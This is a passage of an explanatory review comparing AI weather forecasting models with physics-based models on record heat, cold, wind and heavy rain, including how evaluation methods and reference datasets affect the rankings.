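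Many of these records endangered nobody. If the warmest previous January temperature in a grid cell was 12°C, then 13°C in January 2020 is a heat record, even though the cell may be warmer than that on most days in May. The benchmark therefore tests how the models perform on weather beyond the previous extremes for a place and time of year, whether or not that weather is dangerous.

It also defines what is new to a model fairly simply. Zhang and colleagues count a case as out-of-distribution if at least one variable goes beyond its range for that cell and month. A new combination of ordinary values, such as a hot day with strong wind, doesn't count. Checking for new combinations is impractical with so many variables, and some researchers argue that almost all new data would qualify. But translocation might be enough to forecast many of these records, as it apparently was for Dubai's rain.

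The team didn't update the records after 2017, because a model doesn't learn from weather that occurs after its training period. GraphCast is a partial exception, because the version that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019. Some of the 2020 records may therefore not have been more extreme than the weather in its training data.

Like Lam and colleagues, the researchers excluded rain from the benchmark because ERA5's rainfall values are biased, so the results can't be applied to floods.

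### Better on most weather, worse on records

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather didn't. All three had smaller wind errors at nearly every lead time.

For record heat, cold and wind, the ranking reversed, and HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for forecasts up to a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

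The AI models are less far behind HRES in the second week, whereas smoothing, which grows with lead time, might be expected to put them further behind. This is some evidence for another cause, but not strong evidence, because HRES's errors also grow with lead time and could narrow the gap on their own.

### Errors that grow with the margin

The AI models' forecasts were consistently too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. It underestimated the larger heat and wind records somewhat, but much less than the AI models did.

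Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Suppose the July record in a grid cell is 38°C and a model has a hard cap there, so it can't forecast anything higher. Its forecast will be at least 1°C too low if the temperature reaches 39°C, and at least 5°C too low if it reaches 43°C. With a soft cap, the error grows more slowly as temperatures rise above the record, because some forecasts do exceed the record, but not often enough or by enough.

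During the 2021 heatwave in the northwestern United States and Canada, temperatures broke local records by up to 5°C, as Tandon (2026) notes in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI weather models on that heatwave and three other episodes of extreme heat or cold. They also found that errors grew linearly with the size of the extreme, and they derived the same relationship mathematically. They deliberately left out physics-based models, so their results can't show whether HRES would have done better.

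A cold bias from training on a cooler climate would not by itself explain the benchmark models' errors, because they were too warm on cold records. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, a 2025 study, did find that AI weather models were too cold in recent conditions, with training data centred 25 to 30 years before the period they were forecasting. This bias could make heat records harder to forecast, but on its own it would have been an advantage on cold records. The benchmark models also did not have large errors in one direction across all the weather of 2020. GraphCast's temperatures were slightly too low overall, and FuXi's were too high in forecasts more than a week ahead.

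The pattern in the errors is easier to establish than the cap it suggests. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues changed only the training data, so they could attribute the failure to missing examples. Zhang and colleagues compared finished models that differ from HRES in almost everything, which makes the cause harder to isolate. All three AI models also produce single forecasts, which can be smoothed in a way that looks much like a cap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the smoothing but see "a structural extrapolation problem" in the errors.

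GraphCast's forecast for Dubai also went well above the local maximum in its training data, so if there is a cap on forecasts, it doesn't apply to every variable and place. Zhang and colleagues cite this case, but their benchmark suggests that such successes are less common than one would hope, at least for temperature and wind.

### Precision and recall

For warnings, whether a forecast crosses a threshold often matters more than the exact temperature it predicts. The team therefore checked whether each forecast exceeded the record and scored these yes-or-no results with two standard measures.

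Precision = records correctly forecast ÷ all records forecast

Recall = records correctly forecast ÷ all records that occurred

Suppose 1,000 records occur and a model forecasts 400, of which 300 come true. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%. The other 100 forecasts are false alarms, and the model misses 700 records.

The AI models forecast too few heat, cold and wind records, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about as many records as its own reference data contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. A correct total does not prove skill, because a model could forecast the right number of records but put them all in the wrong places.

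If a model has low recall because its forecasts are too cautious, a weather service might be able to fix this by raising them all a little. The researchers tested this by shifting the forecasts up and down by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of how much the forecasts for that cell and month usually vary. Where the standard deviation is 4°C, raising a forecast by half a standard deviation adds 2°C. Raising the forecasts catches more records but usually produces more false alarms, and plotting precision against recall for every shift gives a curve.

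HRES had a better curve than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, and it also outperformed Pangu-Weather and FuXi. A weather service using one of the AI models would have had to accept more false alarms to catch the same share of records. Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast outperformed HRES on more moderate extremes, but that advantage evidently didn't extend to records.

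### The checks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways, and HRES did better each time. They ran it for 2018, when the cycle between El Niño and La Niña, which affects temperature records especially in the tropics, was in a different phase. FuXi forecasts weren't available for that year. They also split the 2020 results by season and region, and in another test counted only the largest record in each cell and month, so that a long heatwave wouldn't count again every twelve hours.

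The main test included few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia, largely because of the times of day it covered. The definition of a record uses four times a day, but the test used only midnight and noon UTC, when it is evening or morning in much of those regions, so it missed the afternoon heat there. A further test at 06 and 18 UTC included more records from these regions, and the ranking of the models didn't change.

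Defining records by calendar month causes a smaller problem, because a very warm 1 June counts only if it beats the hottest days of late June. The team also tried comparing each day with the 31 days centred on it. This gave fewer records, about 70% of which were also records under the monthly definition.

| Basis for the 2020 records | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, calendar month | 162,751 | 32,991 | 53,345 |
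| ERA5, 31-day window | 90,471 | 18,054 | – |
| HRES starting states, calendar month | 170,136 | 109,155 | 338,235 |

The last row shows a more important check, which used the same reference data for every model. As is standard practice, the main test scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting states, known as HRES-fc0. For the check, the researchers tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and scored them and HRES against HRES-fc0. HRES again performed best, even though the operational GraphCast had received extra training on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

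Switching the reference data also increased the number of wind records sixfold, possibly because HRES has a finer grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues later retested the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and found that the temperature rankings depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues dispute that single AI forecasts can be compared with HRES at all.

The AI models in the main test had one data advantage over HRES, because they started from ERA5. Its states for midnight and noon use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for HRES-fc0, so the AI models started with information that no forecaster would have had at the time.

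The team also addressed the bias that comes from picking test cases by their outcome, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would look excellent if we checked only the days with records. To avoid this bias, the researchers selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases. This check excludes every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, so it tests the predicted intensity but not how often GraphCast missed a record.

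None of the checks used weather station measurements, and all involved single-forecast models. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who wasn't involved in the study, told Tandon that the three AI models belong to an "older generation". According to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), the study's researchers have since begun testing AI ensembles and suspect that these will have similar limits because they learn from the same data.

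### Do several AI models count as several opinions?

Forecasters compare models partly to see whether they agree. Agreement between three models is reassuring if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each model misses half of all records. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only one record in eight. If they always miss the same records, all three will miss half, and the second and third models won't catch any record that the first one missed.

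Zhang and colleagues compared where and when each model forecast a record two days ahead. The AI models' forecasts were positively correlated, and the researchers conclude that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because of biases in their common training data. The correlation doesn't quite prove that the models share errors, because two good forecasts made independently would also agree whenever both were right.

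In forecasts from 30 dates, Garg and colleagues found that their ten AI models shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 60% five days ahead, although the networks differ widely in design. These figures describe the general weather pattern, not records in particular. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because all the forecasts started from the same ERA5 data and no model can predict the weather perfectly. Even so, agreement among the ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasts would be.

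HRES is a more useful check on an AI forecast because it calculates the weather differently, and Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model. But HRES isn't fully independent. In daily forecasting, both kinds of model usually start from a physics-based analysis, and an error in that analysis can make both forecasts wrong.

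## Record heat, cold and wind in 2022: AI ensembles against a physics-based ensemble

The 2020 benchmark chose its cases by their outcome and tested only AI models that produce single forecasts. Critics object to that combination because smoothing makes these models underpredict the extremes on any set of days chosen for being extreme, even if the models have learned a lot about the weather.

Two studies from October 2026 compare AI ensembles with the physics-based IFS ensemble on record-breaking weather in 2022. Wessel and colleagues studied heat, and Van Velthoven and colleagues studied heat, cold and wind. The AI ensembles mostly did better in both, but some rankings depended on which dataset the study treated as the truth.

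### Why a perfect average forecast looks too low

Suppose the best forecast anyone could make today of tomorrow's highest temperature is a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A model that predicts the average perfectly would forecast 38°C, and its errors would cancel out over many such days.

About one day in six went above 40°C. Those days averaged 41.05°C, so if we score the forecast on them alone, it looks 3.05°C too low. On the days above 42°C, about one in 44, the average was 42.75°C and the forecast looks 4.75°C too low. The model made the same correct forecast every time, and it looks worse only because we left out the cooler days that would have balanced the hot ones.

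Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall of a perfect mean forecast and usually increases it. A model with no soft cap would therefore show much the same growth in errors that Zhang and colleagues read as a sign of one, so that growth is poor evidence for a cap.

This is the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it with simulated forecasters in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One, the perfect forecaster, used all the available information correctly. Another, the "extremist", added 2.5 standard deviations to every perfect forecast. Across 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67), but on the highest 5% of outcomes its error was lower (1.61 against 2.12).

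*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk of a disaster if they expect their forecasts to be checked only after one happens.

### Why HRES did better on the selected days

The dilemma explains why the AI models looked bad on records. It doesn't fully explain why HRES looked better, because HRES was subject to the same kind of selection. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the bell curve above, its forecasts would average 38°C on the days that went over 40°C, which is 3.05°C too low on average, the same as the mean forecast. Its root-mean-square error would be larger, at 3.75°C against 3.18°C for the mean forecast. HRES would do better only in recall, because one in six of its forecasts would exceed 40°C and the mean forecast never would.

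Wessel and colleagues argue that selecting observed records favours HRES because a single physics-based run doesn't shrink towards the average. They found that HRES was above the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. But a random draw from a bell curve would be above the average only half the time, so something else must have helped HRES. It may have been the grid, which was finer than the ensemble's in 2022 and which HRES shares with the data used to score it. The choice of reference data does matter a great deal.

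### Scores that count both misses and false alarms

Testers can avoid the dilemma by setting the threshold in advance, scoring forecasts for every day, not only record days, and evaluating the stated probabilities.

The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event, so lower is better. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The score penalizes both low probabilities before a record and high probabilities before an ordinary day. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of zero and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper score, like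 the CRPS.

The Brier score takes no account of the margin. A forecast that gives the right chance of passing 40°C gets the same score whether its hottest members show 41°C or 50°C. The threshold-weighted CRPS covers the margin as well. The ordinary CRPS is equal to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and the weighted version adds up only those above a chosen value *t*:

twCRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*, taken from *z* = *t* upwards

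Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, *y* is the outcome, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, a simpler way to get the score is to raise every member below *t* to *t*, do the same to the outcome, and calculate the CRPS as usual.

Suppose the record is 40°C and five ensemble members forecast 38, 39, 40, 41 and 43°C. Raising values below the record to 40°C changes the forecasts to 40, 40, 40, 41 and 43°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, the average distance from these adjusted forecasts to the outcome is 1.6°C. Subtracting half the average distance between members, 0.7°C, gives a score of 0.9°C. If the temperature reaches only 37°C, the outcome is also raised to 40°C and the score is 0.1°C, a penalty for the two members that forecast a record. An ensemble with all its members below 40°C would score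 2.0°C if the temperature reached 42°C and zero if it reached 37°C. The ensemble with two members above the record therefore does better on average if the temperature reaches 42°C, rather than 37°C, on more than about one in twelve such days.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restores the correct ranking of the forecasters. With the threshold set at the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

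A forecast can score well even if its probabilities are unreliable, so both 2022 studies also look at calibration in the tail, meaning calibration for extreme values alone. Records should happen as often as the forecasts imply, and when a record is broken, the margin should be consistent with those the ensemble forecast as likely.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast with the IFS ensemble, over land and up to five days ahead. They defined a heat record as a temperature above the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017 in the same grid cell, calendar month and hour of the day, so a very warm night could count as a record. All forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses. The study used HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES, as the reference data.

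The team also tested the IFS ensemble with the standard statistical correction, which they fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records above every member, all lead times | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | – | 39–45% | 148 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 95 |
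| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 97 |

The third column shows how many records a forecaster would have missed even by looking at the hottest member of the ensemble. The raw IFS ensemble missed about two in five. The corrected version missed as few as the AI ensembles did, but unlike them it forecast far more records than occurred, which is why its Brier score improved less.

The AI ensembles' advantage over the raw IFS ensemble fell from about 30% half a day ahead to 14–18% five days ahead. It also varied by region. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by more than 30% in Asia. In Australia and the southern middle latitudes, the improvement was 9–12% for WeatherNext 2 and only 1–2% for GenCast.

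The heatwave of July 2022 brought the United Kingdom its first temperature of 40°C. In forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead for London at noon UTC on 19 July, every member of the IFS ensemble predicted a lower temperature than the one in HRES-fc0. The AI ensembles, GenCast in particular, still gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the HRES-fc0 value. But the AI ensembles weren't always closer. For Brussels, they at first forecast too much heat, while the IFS ensemble forecast too little at every lead time examined.

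The AI ensembles had a smaller lead when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the station records, with every member forecasting too low a temperature, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. Part of the reason for these misses is probably that a value for a 28 km grid cell can't capture the hottest spot inside it. Weather services normally correct for such local differences, but the team did not.

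Some of these records may also have been within the range of the models' training data. WeatherNext 2 was trained on weather up to 2021, so that data may have included temperatures as high as a 2022 value that broke the 1979–2017 maximum at the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only values beyond the extremes of 1979–2021.

### Further beyond the record

Their study covers four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), and two research models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. The team compared them with the IFS ensemble at lead times of two to ten days, on a coarse grid with cells about 170 km wide at the equator. The main test used ERA5 as the reference.

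They also moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on the standard deviation of the monthly extreme at that place from year to year. If the July record is 40°C and the hottest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43°C.

| Extreme | Improvement in twCRPS at the record, 2 days ahead | Same, two standard deviations beyond the record | Cases beyond the deeper threshold |
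|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 28 |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 203 |
| Wind | 16–19% for three models, −29% for GenCast-mini | Positive for three models, −37% for GenCast-mini | 200 |

The advantage shrank with lead time. Ten days ahead, the gain at the record was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

The heat results need careful reading, although they look impressive, especially at the higher threshold. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time exceeded that threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The score covers every day, so most of the evidence at that threshold comes from days when nothing extreme happened.

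Van Velthoven and colleagues split each model's improvement over the IFS ensemble into days with a record and days without. For heat two days ahead, with the threshold at the record, days without a record accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three models. WeatherNext 2 was hardly better than the IFS ensemble when a record fell, but it gave less probability to records that never came. At the deeper threshold, WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini scored worse than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases, but better overall because they gave fewer false alarms.

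The IFS ensemble was easy to beat because it forecast heat beyond the deeper threshold 8.3 times as often as ERA5 shows it happening. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast it about two-thirds as often as it happened, and the other two more than twice as often. These figures seem to conflict with those of Wessel and colleagues, who found that the raw IFS ensemble forecast too few heat records, but the two teams used different grids, thresholds and reference data. If the IFS runs warmer than ERA5 in some region, it will keep crossing a threshold taken from ERA5 even when it forecasts the day's weather correctly. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the AI models' growing advantage for heat.

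Fewer false alarms help anyone who issues warnings, but they don't show that a model can predict the worst heatwaves. The evidence for cold is better in this respect, because WeatherNext 2 outperformed the IFS ensemble on cold spells that did happen. In the 203 cases beyond the deeper threshold, its average score was 0.38°C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74°C.

As a group, the AI ensembles had more trouble with wind than with heat or cold. ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also beat it two days ahead, but at ten days they were about 5% worse at the more extreme threshold. At that lead time, WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds more than five times as often as they occurred in ERA5. GenCast-mini was worse than the IFS ensemble throughout, but it is a reduced model on a coarser grid, so its results are weak evidence of how the full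 GenCast would perform.

### How the reference data can reverse a ranking

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 are both imperfect estimates of temperatures worldwide, from different versions of ECMWF's model, and they disagree most about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close in place and time.

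Suppose that for one afternoon in a mountain valley, the temperature is 39°C in ERA5 and 37°C in HRES-fc0. GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5 and started from it, forecasts 38.5°C, and HRES forecasts 37.5°C. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast is wrong by 0.5°C and HRES by 1.5°C. Measured against HRES-fc0, the same forecasts are wrong by 1.5°C and 0.5°C.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found this on a large scale when they retested the 2020 forecasts of HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on their coarse grid. They selected records with ERA5, then measured the errors for those same cases against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead.

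| Records in 2020 | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

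For heat and cold, all three AI models scored better than HRES when checked against ERA5, but worse when checked against HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues' main test scored each model against its own data, which for the heat records in this table would give 0.87°C for HRES and about 1.4°C for the AI models. The same reversal appears in the temperature errors for all the weather of 2020, so it isn't specific to records. It also appears for heat in cases chosen because HRES and an AI model had both forecast a record, a selection that avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

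Changing the dataset used to define records also changes how many warnings would have been right. With heat records based on ERA5, GraphCast correctly forecast 34% of them, and 74% of its record forecasts came true. HRES correctly forecast 25%, and 35% of its record forecasts came true. With records based on HRES-fc0, HRES correctly forecast 68% and GraphCast 40%, and similar shares of their record forecasts came true.

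The results for AI ensembles are no less sensitive to the choice of verification dataset. When verified against HRES-fc0, the three trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS ensemble on heat just beyond the record, though most of them again did better at more extreme thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which was also trained on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from it, stayed ahead. Wessel and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their finer grid. When verified against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records at 72 hours, when it is night over most land, while WeatherNext 2 and GenCast stayed ahead at 84 hours. Most of the AI ensembles' losses came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0, because high probabilities for those records counted as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5.

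Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two datasets because it comes from a newer model with a finer grid and more observations. The station results support this view, at least for these two AI ensembles. When the researchers adjusted the Brier score for the disagreement between the datasets, the AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble whichever dataset they treated as the truth. Station measurements aren't fully independent, because both datasets incorporate them, but no model in the comparison trained on them directly.

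### What a forecast that runs too low can still tell

The older single-forecast models may also be more useful for predicting extremes than they appear from their raw forecasts. If a model tends to forecast 36°C before a day of 39°C, and rarely at other times, a forecaster who knows this can treat a forecast of 36°C as a sign of dangerous heat.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, turned this idea into a score. They take all of a model's single forecasts for one place and find the probabilities that would have fitted the outcomes best, provided that a higher forecast never implies a lower chance of exceeding any given value. Then they calculate the CRPS of those probabilities. Because every model's forecasts are recalibrated this way, no model gains an advantage from a constant bias or its choice of training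 loss. In a simulation, they derived three single forecasts from the same information: the mean, the median and a high value with only a 10% chance of exceedance. The forecasts' root-mean-square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but the recalibrated score was 3.52 for all three.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the threshold-weighted version to the monthly records of 2020, with ERA5 as the reference for every model. GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time tested. Its advantage on 24-hour rainfall was largest at short lead times. This suggests that AI forecasts contain more information about extreme rain than their predicted amounts indicate, but the evidence is weak because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable.

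The score measures potential skill, because the procedure fits the probabilities to the same outcomes that it then scores. A weather service has to fit them to past data. Biegert and colleagues note that probabilities fitted this way cover only values that have already occurred, so the chance of a new record is always zero and every model gets the same score. To use a model's information about a coming record in a warning, a service would need a correction method that can give some probability to values outside the past data.

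They also describe a follow-up on the records of 2022, done with the original 2020 study's lead author. It compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, using the same data to start and score all four. HRES did best when the team looked only at observed records. On the recalibrated score, it was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mainly misses, while those of HRES were mainly false alarms. The rankings differed mostly because of poor calibration, and much less because one kind of model was worse at telling record days from ordinary ones.

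### What survives of the 2020 finding

The practical warning in the 2020 study still holds for single forecasts. A weather service that compared GraphCast's raw output with a fixed threshold would miss many records. It would miss more wind records than if it used HRES, whichever reference the forecasts were checked against. In the retest by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast caught 22% of the wind records in ERA5 and HRES caught 43%, although GraphCast raised far fewer false alarms.

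HRES also had smaller errors on observed wind records no matter which dataset was used to select the cases or measure the errors, so the choice of reference data can't explain that result. Smoothing may explain it, because averaging winds from different directions lowers the forecast speed, a problem that temperature forecasts don't have.

In one of the original temperature checks, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and the operational GraphCast against HRES-fc0, and HRES still forecast records better. Its finer grid may have helped, but the result could also reflect a real weakness in the older AI models.

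The broader claim that AI weather models have a structural problem with records has lost most of its support for temperature. Good AI ensembles give useful probabilities of local record heat and cold, and at least for heat, their probabilities are better than the IFS ensemble's, even after a standard correction. They may do this by learning from similar weather elsewhere in the world, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai. Neither 2022 study removed anything from the training data, so neither contradicts the cyclone experiment, in which the models had no comparable storms to learn from anywhere. Wessel and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

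Neither study tested rain. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, and a single year provides hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases to score, while extreme rain is patchy and much rarer. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast rain more extreme than any in the historical record.

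## Heavy rain in South Korea and India: how the peaks are lost

A forecast can put heavy rain in the right part of a country and still greatly underestimate how much will fall. Hong and colleagues (2026) found this when they ran GraphCast for ten of South Korea's wettest days in the summer of 2020. They compared it with the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a physics-based regional weather model, and checked both against 549 weather stations.

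GraphCast matched the overall pattern of rain better than WRF on a similar grid, according to Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026). Its median correlation with the station measurements was about 0.54, against 0.46 for WRF. But GraphCast missed peaks of more than 100 mm in 24 hours on eight of the ten days.

### How a good pattern score can hide a missed peak

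Correlation measures whether the forecast is high where the measurements are high, and it ignores whether the amounts match. A forecast of exactly half the observed rain at every station has a perfect correlation of 1.

Smooth forecasts also tend to get higher correlations than sharp ones that are slightly out of place. Suppose that, of five stations in a row, only the middle one gets rain, and it gets 100 mm. A forecast of 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 mm has a correlation of 0.80 with the measurements, although its peak is 70 mm too low. A forecast of 100 mm at the second station and nothing elsewhere has a correlation of −0.25. Most forecasters deciding whether to issue a flood warning for the district would prefer the second forecast. GraphCast's higher correlation in South Korea may therefore be partly due to its smoother rain forecasts.

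### The missing rain over the Sobaek Mountains

The Sobaek Mountains, in the south of the country, helped show where the forecasts had too little rain. When southwesterly winds push moist air up the slopes, the air cools, its vapour condenses and more rain falls than over lower ground. On the ten days, stations in the region affected by the mountains measured an average of about 20 mm more rain in 24 hours than stations in a comparison region at similar latitudes.

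| Source | Extra rain in the mountain region, 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Stations | About 20 mm |
| GraphCast, 25 km grid | About 8 mm |
| WRF, 27 km grid | About 14 mm |
| WRF, 9 km grid | About 12 mm |
| WRF, 3 km grid | About 18 mm |

Hong and colleagues first checked whether GraphCast had brought too little moisture to the area. The winds in its forecasts carried 698 kg of water vapour per second across each metre of width, compared with 722 kg in WRF on the 27 km grid. This 3% difference can't explain the missing rain, though comparing two models doesn't show that either had the true amount. The forecasts diverged over the mountains, where GraphCast's air rose more slowly and much less extra rain fell.

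WRF uses equations to calculate rain from rising moist air. GraphCast instead predicts upward motion and rain as separate outputs of one network, so the weak ascent didn't necessarily cause the weak rain. Both could come from what the network learned about mountains.

A coarse grid flattens mountains, so modelled air rises over them too slowly. A wind of 15 metres per second that meets a ridge rising 1,000 m over 20 km has to climb at 0.75 metres per second. If the ridge averages out to 500 m in a 28 km grid cell next to a lowland cell, the same wind climbs at only about 0.27 metres per second. ERA5's model has a similarly coarse grid, so the data GraphCast learned from probably had too little ascent over narrow ranges.

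### How much of the gap comes from the grid

To test how much the finer detail mattered, the researchers averaged the rain from the higher-resolution WRF runs onto a 27 km grid, which removes any peak too small for a coarse grid to show. The WRF runs still produced about 64% to 88% of the observed extra rain, compared with about 42% for GraphCast.

The test doesn't remove every advantage of a fine grid, because those runs had calculated the airflow over more detailed mountains before the averaging. WRF's 27 km run is a better check, and it produced 14 mm more rain than GraphCast on nearly the same grid. Refining WRF's grid to 3 km added only about 4 mm, and the 9 km run did slightly worse than the 27 km one. Resolution therefore explains part of the gap between GraphCast and the stations, but probably not most of it.

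Smoothing may well be why GraphCast missed the falls above 100 mm, but it doesn't easily explain the rest. A forecast that perfectly averaged the possible outcomes would still get a region's average rain right over many days. It would predict too little rain on days selected for being wet, but WRF should do so by about as much if it starts from equally good information, as in the earlier temperature example. GraphCast seems to have learned to predict too little rain in the mountains.

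That conclusion rests on ten days and two systems that differ in many ways. The WRF figures are averages over 27 versions of the model that use different formulas for small-scale physics, whereas GraphCast produced a single simulation. WRF also started earlier, partly to let the calculation settle. Because the comparison includes only very wet days, it can't show how often either model would have falsely forecast a flood.

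### Good at 10 mm, worst at 50 mm

Tests over whole seasons in the same region show the rainfall amounts at which problems begin. Lee, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, compared GraphCast with HRES and several versions of South Korea's physics-based model for the summer of 2024. They tested forecasts up to three days ahead against radar rain estimates.

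GraphCast predicted at least 1 mm of rain in six hours too often. At 10 mm it did better than all the physics-based models. At 25 mm it predicted too few events, as did the other global models. At 50 mm it had the worst results of any model in the comparison, while the two regional models with a 3 km grid did relatively well. The researchers scored every forecast on a 2 km grid, which puts a model with 28 km cells at a disadvantage, but GraphCast still did best at 10 mm on that grid.

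Oh, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven forecasts of extreme weather in East Asia*, found a similar turning point in 2023. AI models, particularly GraphCast, forecast rain one to three days ahead better than South Korea's operational model, but their performance dropped markedly for falls of 30 mm or more in six hours. The Korea Meteorological Administration has run GraphCast and two other AI models since 2024. Drawing on that experience, Shin, Choi and Park (2026) report in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models* that AI models tend to underestimate heavy summer rain, and they call for methods to correct this bias.

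A weather service that tested GraphCast only on moderate rain would have had good reason to adopt it, but would not have known how well it forecasts rain heavy enough to cause a flood.

### India's monsoon, measured with rain gauges

India gets up to 80% of its yearly rain in the summer monsoon. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, evaluated seven AI weather models over India against observations. They tested rain forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast against gridded data from up to 6,995 gauges for the 2022 and 2024 monsoons.

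All three models' one-day forecasts closely followed the daily average rainfall over the whole country. They were slightly too wet, though part of the difference may arise because gauges catch too little rain due to wind and splashing. The forecasts for individual places were less accurate. In all four regions examined, every model predicted too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too much light and moderate rain. These two errors partly cancel in a national average, which is why the average looked so accurate.

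| Model | Typical error in daily rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Lowest one day ahead in all four regions in 2024; lower than AIFS's at most lead times in 2022 | Clearly too little in all four regions |
| AIFS | Lower than GraphCast's at longer lead times in 2024 | Too little, but closest to the gauges |
| GenCast | Grew fastest with lead time | Too little; three days ahead, it missed most of the peaks in Kerala |

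GraphCast had the smallest errors one day ahead in 2024 but underestimated the heaviest rain more than the other two models. A weather service that chose a model by its average error would have picked the one least suited to flood warnings.

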